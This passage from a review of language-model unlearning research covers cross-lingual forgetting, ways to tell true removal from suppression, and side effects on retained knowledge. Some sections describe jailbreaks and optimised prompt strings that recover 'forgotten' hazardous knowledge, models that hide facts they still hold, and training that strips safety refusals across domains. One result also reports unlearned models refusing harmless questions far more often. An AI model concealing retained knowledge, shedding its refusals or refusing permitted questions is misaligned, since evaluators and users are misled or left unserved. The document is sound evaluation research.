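On average, the methods lowered scores too far in every language. Even in the languages not used for unlearning, scores fell below 0.208, the score of a model that never learned the facts but whose answers still share some words with the correct ones by chance. Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting remains incomplete in these other languages, because scores there are higher than in the language used for unlearning. But forgetting was incomplete only for particular combinations, such as GA in Arabic, which left an average of 0.221 in the other languages, and GradDiff from Bengali to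 English.

After unlearning with NPO or SimNPO, the model kept nearly all the neighbouring facts in the language used for unlearning, but its score on them fell by more than 40% in the other languages. Testing only the unlearning language would therefore make both methods look selective. Much of the apparent transfer of forgetting to the other languages is probably a general loss of the recently taught facts.

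The most extreme case is NPO in Arabic, in a second part of the benchmark with fewer facts per language. The model kept a score of 0.596 on neighbouring facts in Arabic, but averaged only 0.030 on them in the other nine languages, which include English and Swahili. The original model averaged about 0.80. A developer who tested only in Arabic would miss the loss in the other languages. Because the model got almost all the neighbouring facts wrong in those languages, its low scores on the target facts there are no evidence that the forgetting had transferred.

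The training procedure helps explain this result. The retain loss used only Arabic examples, so nothing protected the neighbouring facts in other languages. Shao and colleagues also chose the learning rate and stopping point based on scores in the language used for unlearning, as a developer working in one language would. Xiang and colleagues used a lower learning rate and ten retain examples for every forget example, and their models lost almost nothing in the other languages.

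Some of the Arabic result may reflect a change of language rather than lost knowledge. If the model had started answering English questions in Arabic, its answers would have almost no overlap with the correct English ones. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues saw a similar switch in Aya, which tended to answer Indonesian questions in English after GradDiff in Indonesian.

In that second part of the benchmark, the model should instead forget a fact in one language and still give it in the others, as when a legal or cultural reason for the request applies to only one language. None of the six methods came close to this. The best kept an average overlap of only 0.179 in the other languages, down from 0.807 for the original model. Shao and colleagues call this a stress test of control, since a model that can still state a fact in nine languages hasn't lost it. The novelist wants the model to forget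 him in every language, so this failure would matter to him only if it also removed facts about other people.

Unlearning seemed to transfer much better for stereotypes than for facts, but this result is also open to question. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues gave Aya multiple-choice questions, such as what nationality a wealthy person is, and trained it to choose "Unknown" instead of the stereotyped nationality. After training in English, the model chose stereotyped answers much less often in all the other languages.

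"Unknown" is always an acceptable answer on this test, so a model that had just learned to choose it whenever possible would do equally well. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues noticed that without an extra loss term, the model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions. Neutral answers in Japanese rose substantially whichever language they used for training, but the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text, so part of the apparent improvement may be due to damage to the model's Japanese.

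Xiang and colleagues applied GA to a model that had learned the facts only in Chinese. Unlearning in English lowered the Chinese score by 79 points, while unlearning in Chinese lowered it by only 40. This is another warning sign, because if GA were removing specific facts, unlearning in the language the model had learned them in should work at least as well.

### Unlearning in several languages

The simplest remedy is to translate the anchor examples. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment with facts taught in all five languages, unlearning in three of them had a large effect on the other two:

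| Unlearned in | Points lost in languages left out | Points lost there with English alone |
|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, Russian | German 84, Turkish 75 | German 45, Turkish 49 |
| English, German, Turkish | Chinese 58, Russian 63 | Chinese 8, Russian 19 |
| English, German, Russian | Chinese 68, Turkish 79 | Chinese 8, Turkish 49 |

The scores on other authors fell by at most two points, even in the languages left out of training, so the model didn't get worse in general. The drop in Chinese is especially surprising because English, German and Turkish each lowered the Chinese score by no more than 8 points when used alone. Using three languages also tripled the number of forget examples and probably lengthened the training, so the variety of languages may not explain the whole gain.

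Lizzo and Heck tried the same idea with UNLEARN, leaving out one language at a time. On Llama 4, the test value for Hindi rose from 0.085 after unlearning in English alone to 0.123 after unlearning in all the other versions, which was enough to pass. Those versions probably included Hindi in Latin letters, so Hindi wasn't left out entirely. They report an improvement for every language they left out, but on Aya-23, Spanish scored lower after unlearning in the other languages (0.165) than after unlearning in English alone (0.248). Both values pass, and a higher passing value doesn't necessarily mean that the model has forgotten more.

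Translating three questions about the novelist takes little work, although it adds no new facts about him. The reviewers' high acceptance rates suggest that machine translation is good enough for short factual questions. The developer should include languages with different scripts and the language in which most texts about the novelist appeared. The retain examples need translating too, or the model may lose information about other people in the languages those examples don't cover.

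Editing the shared directions is a more direct way to reach every language, but the evidence for it is narrower, coming from one research group and from invented facts that the models had learned in fine-tuning. Finding the shared directions also requires the same facts in several languages, so the developer still needs translations. UNLEARN didn't transfer reliably from a single language. On Llama 3, unlearning in ordinary Hindi failed the test in English, Spanish and Italian.

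ICCU, a method from May 2026, leaves the model's knowledge unchanged and adds a filter that refuses questions about the target. The filter uses multilingual embeddings, which are meant to place a question close to its translations, so a few examples in one language could cover many others if the embeddings work well in those languages. But the model still holds every fact about the novelist, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the filter. The filter may also miss questions that describe him without naming him, if they are too unlike the examples.

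## Telling removal from suppression and general damage

After a change to its weights, a model may fail a paraphrased question about the novelist because it has lost the fact (removal), because the weights still store the fact but the model doesn't output it, much as if a filter blocked it (suppression), or because the model has become worse at similar questions, such as those about other writers (general damage). Testing more wordings and scoring the one that reveals the most can expose suppression, but it can't prove removal, because an untested prompt might still recover the fact.

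Each pair of explanations needs its own measurement:

| To tell apart | Measure | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and general damage | Answers about similar people or subjects | A damaged model fails these too |
| Removal and suppression | Internal states, and the speed of relearning | A suppressing model still encodes the facts or relearns them quickly |
| Suppression and general damage | Both of the above | A suppressing model answers about similar people and relearns quickly; a badly damaged one does neither |

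### Neighbouring questions and relearning

The coreset and EMBER experiments treated fast relearning as a sign that knowledge remained. Slow relearning is harder to read. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, with WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge as the target. They tested the models on the WMDP questions and on neighbouring subjects such as virology and computer security. They then gave nearly all of the models the same small amount of relearning. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost, and the percentage points it regained on WMDP:

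| Method | Lost on WMDP | Lost on neighbouring subjects | Regained on WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBLIVIATE | 0.6 | 0.0 | less than 1 |
| RMU | 48.4 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9 | 49.2 | 30.2 |
| GA | 55.1 | 57.4 | about 1 or less |

Slow relearning is evidence of removal only if the model fails the target questions and still answers the neighbouring ones. GA's model had collapsed and was guessing on neighbouring subjects as well, although GA looks like the most thorough of the methods that had any effect when judged by relearning alone. OBLIVIATE's model had not forgotten the target material, so it had nothing to regain.

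Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the model's gradients on each kind of text. By this measure, NPO affected neighbouring texts about twice as much as the forget texts, although accuracy fell less on neighbouring questions (16.4%) than on WMDP (29.4%). Across the 12 methods, the gradient gap between target and neighbours was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy gap (−0.13). The gradient changes may reflect damage that the questions don't detect, or they may have no practical effect. The experiment doesn't show which, so questions about neighbouring subjects remain the more direct test.

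### Models whose state is known

A probe's 15% accuracy in reading a forgotten fact means little without a comparison to its accuracy on a model that never learned the fact. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, November 2026) calibrated several diagnostics this way.

Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to make them forget 48. Another 48 people appeared in no training text. Every answer was one of 12 cities that the models write as a single token, so all the diagnostics measured the same piece of knowledge. Kaleem then built three kinds of model for comparison:

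- **Present:** the model learned the facts and never went through unlearning.
- **Absent:** the model had the same training, minus all texts about the 48 people.
- **Suppressed:** the model went through NPO with its lower layers frozen. Those layers process every prompt exactly as before, so they must still contain the facts.

To keep general damage out of the comparison, Kaleem used the first point in training where a model got at most 15% of the forgotten cities right, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the other people, and predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. GradDiff never reached this point on either model. RMU reached it only on Qwen3. Two of the three NPO runs on Qwen3 needed a looser limit on the damage to ordinary text.

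Each diagnostic gives a score for each forgotten person. Kaleem compared these scores with those from the absent model using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from the tested model is higher than one from the absent model. A value of 0.5 means that the diagnostic doesn't distinguish the two models.

Questions couldn't separate the suppressed models from the absent one. The AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.55 with the original wordings and between 0.51 and 0.58 with paraphrases. The internal diagnostics could. One of them, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. The table gives the results for Qwen3, except that the range for relearning in the suppressed models also includes GPT-2:

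| Diagnostic | Suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens on the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

To measure relearning, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half.

Kaleem concludes that the diagnostics contradict each other on real unlearning methods, since probes suggest that the facts are gone and relearning suggests that they remain. The contradiction is clear for RMU (0.50 against 0.82) but much less clear for NPO on Qwen3, where the two ranges are practically the same. The contrast for NPO appears when Kaleem rescales the scores to put the absent model at 0 and the present model at 1. NPO then scores 0.01 to 0.11 on a middle-layer probe and 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning. But the present model already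 answers nearly every question, so it has little room to gain from relearning and is a poor reference point. Kaleem acknowledges that this scale is unstable, and also ran the relearning test on only one absent model, so it is unknown how much its results vary by chance.

The probability of the correct answer distinguished every unlearned model from the absent model. On Qwen3, the absent model gave the true city an average log-probability of −11.4. The suppressed models averaged about −70, NPO was 23 to 46 below the absent model, and RMU was 8 below it. Never having learned where someone was born would not make the true city's probability this low. General damage explains part of the drop, because NPO also lowered the probabilities for people the model had never learned about, but the probabilities for the forgotten people fell further.

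This test shows that a method has made an answer less likely, but not that the model still holds the knowledge. A method would also fail if it erased a fact completely and then made the answer less likely than it is in a model that never saw the fact. Running the test takes little compute, but a developer must first spend the compute to train a matching model without the facts.

Kaleem's earlier rule classified unlearning as specific if internal states moved at least 1.5 times as far for the forgotten people as for the untaught ones. The rule failed calibration because on GPT-2 it rejected a mathematical procedure that provably removes all information a linear probe could read, and on Qwen3 it accepted a model whose knowledge had only been suppressed.

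The calibration covers only one way of hiding facts, leaving them in the lower layers. One-token facts in small models are also easy for probes to detect.

In July, Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, compared unlearned models with known ones, using invented facts and nine small models. They found that choosing the unlearned model closest to a retrained one can favour models that still retain the facts, if the comparison uses only the wordings from training. On new paraphrases, the loss of the models that passed was on average 2.82 nats lower than it would be for facts they had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. The lower loss means that these models gave the answers a higher probability, so they had forgotten too little. Kaleem mistakenly cites this as another case of answers pushed too far down.

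Yang and Yeung's own test doesn't need a retrained model. It checks whether the forgotten facts still have a lower loss than invented facts the model was never trained on, after subtracting the base model's loss on each. In 45 trials, it always rejected the model that retained the facts and accepted the retrained model 44 times. The test is weaker at detecting deliberate suppression. When Yang and Yeung lowered the score of each forgotten answer by a fixed amount, it accepted the model in 28 of the 45 trials, though the model retained all the knowledge.

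The number of available facts also limits the test. With $m$ forgotten facts, $n$ unseen ones and $K$ candidate models, it can't reject any candidate at the 5% level unless

$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{0.05}$$

With the novelist's three questions, a developer needs at least three unseen facts to check one model and 12 to choose among 20 models. Unseen facts are easy to invent. But on TOFU the test rejected every candidate, because even a retrained model assigns much higher probability to the true answers than to unrelated new ones. Real biographies probably have the same problem, since a name can hint at a birthplace.

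### When the test supplies the answer

Relearning tests and optimised prompts both give the model new training data or prompt text before checking its output. Feng, Xu and colleagues argued in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (June 2025) that this can teach the model the answers, and that results also depend too much on the format of the test.

Their clearest experiment used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy rose on other questions that it had not seen. Phi-1.5 had never learned about these authors, so it can't have been remembering them. It must have picked up patterns that make the right option easier to guess. A relearning test on TOFU could therefore report a recovery in a model that had truly lost everything. (The dataset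 has ten questions per author. Feng and colleagues describe the two groups of questions as being about different people, and the result depends on that.)

Their argument about prompts starts from how much information a prompt can hold. An earlier attack used a 100-token string to raise an unlearned model's accuracy to almost 55% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. With a vocabulary of 32,000, such a string can hold about 1,500 bits. The answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 four-choice questions take about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them.

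That is only an upper limit. The attackers optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, and can't have learned the answers to the others from those. Feng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, and optimised a string on that model. The string then raised the original Llama's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can raise a score considerably, but not that it does so by supplying facts. The original Llama had not unlearned anything, so the string may have helped it use knowledge it already had.

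The evidence that format matters is stronger. With an attack string, the model's accuracy was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Fine-tuning attacks restored the original accuracy when the researchers scored the letters, but not when they scored the text of the options, particularly after NPO. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data.

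Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much information a test could add and report results for several formats. Later work has mostly used controls to account for the added information. Kaleem gave the absent model the same relearning as the others, so any facts that the procedure itself teaches would show up there too. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) does this for classifiers, counting only recovery beyond that of a retrained model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reteaches 10% or 30% of the forget set and scores only the rest, which rules out direct copying but not guessing from patterns in TOFU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) first matches models on how much they have forgotten, because their recoveries are otherwise hard to compare.

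Test results still depend on format. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success, and that models' resistance to relearning on the target subject differs considerably from their resistance to fine-tuning on other subjects. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), texts with the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones restored almost all of the lost knowledge in about 24 steps, even though they didn't contain it. Texts that resembled the test questions restored much less. If a model recovers nothing after relearning on one kind of text, another kind may still restore the knowledge.

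### Questions with the same syntax

Sentence structure also affects which other knowledge a model loses. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made models forget particular people and compared the damage across several groups of retained questions. Performance dropped more on questions with syntax similar to those in the forget set than on questions about related people or the same field. In an example from *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), unlearning "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", about a sixteenth-century historian, can affect the model's answer to "When was Donald Trump born?"

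A developer who measures damage only with questions about other historians would miss damage to questions with syntax similar to the forgotten ones. Chang and Lee also used these syntactically similar questions as retain examples. This protected questions of that form and worked at least as well as other retain sets on the remaining groups.

The benchmark in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* separates syntax, vocabulary and subject for the Challenger disaster. A question with the same syntax asks how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. One with the same vocabulary asks about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy in per cent after unlearning with an older training set that had no such questions:

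| Method | Same syntax | Same vocabulary | The shuttle itself | Closely related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36 | 70 | 44 | 36 | 86 |
| GradDiff | 6 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 64 |
| NPO | 26 | 58 | 16 | 21 | 85 |
| JensUn | 24 | 64 | 0 | 36 | 88 |
| RMU | 34 | 56 | 0 | 38 | 84 |

The result agrees only partly with Chang and Lee's. GradDiff and JensUn harmed answers to questions with the same syntax more than answers to questions on closely related subjects. NPO did the opposite, and RMU hardly affected either. The worst losses were on harmless facts about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Chang and Lee's experiments had no equivalent of these facts, because their models were supposed to forget everything about a person.

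Adding retain questions of all these kinds raised GradDiff's average accuracy on retained knowledge from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original 51.1%, and also made it forget more of the target facts. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) chooses retain examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's internal representations, because the closest examples are damaged most. This could cover both syntax and subject if questions that share either one with the forget set tend to lie close to it.

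If one of the novelist's three questions is about his father's job, the retain set should include the same question about other people's fathers. Otherwise the model may learn to fail at questions about fathers' jobs in general.

### Harmful and harmless uses of a concept

Some unlearning requests concern only one use of a concept. A developer may want a model to stop helping with phishing but still explain to an office worker how phishing works. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, with 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples covering 68 concepts, such as encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. The harmful answers came from an existing dataset. For each one, GPT-5 wrote a benign question about the same concept and an answer of similar length.

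They first fine-tuned models on both halves of every pair, then unlearned the harmful half with the benign half as the retain set. A language model rated how harmful the answers to harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to benign ones were, each from 0 to 1. The separation score is helpfulness minus harmfulness:

| Model | Harmful, Qwen-2.5-3B | Helpful, Qwen-2.5-3B | Separation, Qwen-2.5-3B | Separation, Llama-3.1-8B |
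|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| GA with retain loss | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| UNDIAL | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Benign half and refusals | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Benign half only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

GA produced the least harmful answers on Qwen, but only because it also ruined the benign ones. RMU did best overall but reached only about half the separation of a model trained on the benign half alone. Larger models did better. RMU scored 0.53 on Qwen-2.5-32B, though the original model of that size already scored 0.38. Using fewer harmful examples raised separation slightly, probably because benign examples then made up a larger share of the training data.

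The refusal-trained model appears to beat every unlearning method, but Kale and Harris warn against taking this result as a recommendation. The model had seen refusals for all the harmful prompts, the test questions closely resembled the training data, and nobody checked whether the harmful capability was still there. More basically, the comparison is uneven because they trained this model from the original one, so it had never learned the harmful answers that the other methods had to remove. The model trained only on the benign half is a fairer comparison. On Qwen, adding refusals made separation worse, because harmfulness stayed at 0.08 while helpfulness fell from 0.64 to 0.42.

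GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the benign ones, so differences in style could have made the task easier than it should be. Kale and Harris also used the same untuned settings for all methods, so tuning might narrow the gap.

### Unlearning that changes behaviour elsewhere

When the target is a behaviour, a developer may want unlearning to spread beyond the training examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported an early case of this, which they called the ripple effect, in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. They trained a model to unlearn its harmful answers to 100 questions, using 1,000 ordinary dialogues as the retain set, and then tested it on 100 different harmful questions.

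Before training, ten hand-written jailbreaks succeeded against Mistral-7B 74.2% of the time on these new questions. After ordinary refusal training they succeeded 27.3% of the time, and after an NPO-based method only 1.7%, although the training included no jailbreaks. The researchers attribute this to the harmful answers staying alike even when jailbreaks make the questions look very different from each other. The answers cluster together in the model's internal representations, and they share steps, such as using a false identity, and opening phrases, such as "Here's a plan".

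The shared openings suggest that the model had partly lost its tendency to start harmful answers, not only the knowledge they contain. The researchers measured how unlikely the harmful answers had become, but they didn't run probes or relearning tests. Kaleem's suppressed models show that a model can still contain an answer it is very unlikely to give.

The side effects depended on how closely harmless questions resembled harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 questions about related harmless knowledge, such as legal uses of a VPN. But on harmless questions written to sound dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 29.6%. A method that redirects internal representations raised that rate only to 5.2% and also stopped most attacks. The ripple effect was weaker for requests such as persuasive disinformation, where Zhang and colleagues think the harmful knowledge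 is too scattered for 100 examples to cover.

Spreading can also remove behaviour that a developer wants to keep. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, considered a developer who needs a model to stop refusing in one domain, for example so that it can help security professionals. They collected several hundred of the model's own refusals in that domain and used NPO to make them less likely. The table shows how often Mistral-7B refused harmful prompts in four domains, in per cent:

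| Model | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Refusals unlearned in cybersecurity | 64.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 |
| Refusals unlearned in safety | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 96.5 |
| Same, with refusals from other domains as retain data | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 94.0 |

Unlearning refusals in cybersecurity had little effect on other domains, except that refusals in safety also dropped. Unlearning refusals in safety also removed most refusals in cybersecurity and more than half of those on bias. General damage can't explain this, since accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%.

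"Emergent misalignment" is a strong name for this result. The term comes from experiments in which models fine-tuned on insecure code began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Mushtaq and colleagues measured only how often models refuse, so their evidence shows lost refusals, not new malicious aims. One likely reason the loss spreads is that refusals are worded similarly whatever the subject, so making them less likely in one domain does the same in others.

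Before unlearning, the model's internal representation of safety prompts overlapped with those of all the other domains, while its representation of cybersecurity prompts overlapped mainly with safety. A developer could use this overlap to predict which domains will lose refusals and add retain examples from them. In the Mistral experiment, adding these examples restored cybersecurity refusals completely but raised refusals on bias only from 39.5% to 56.5%.
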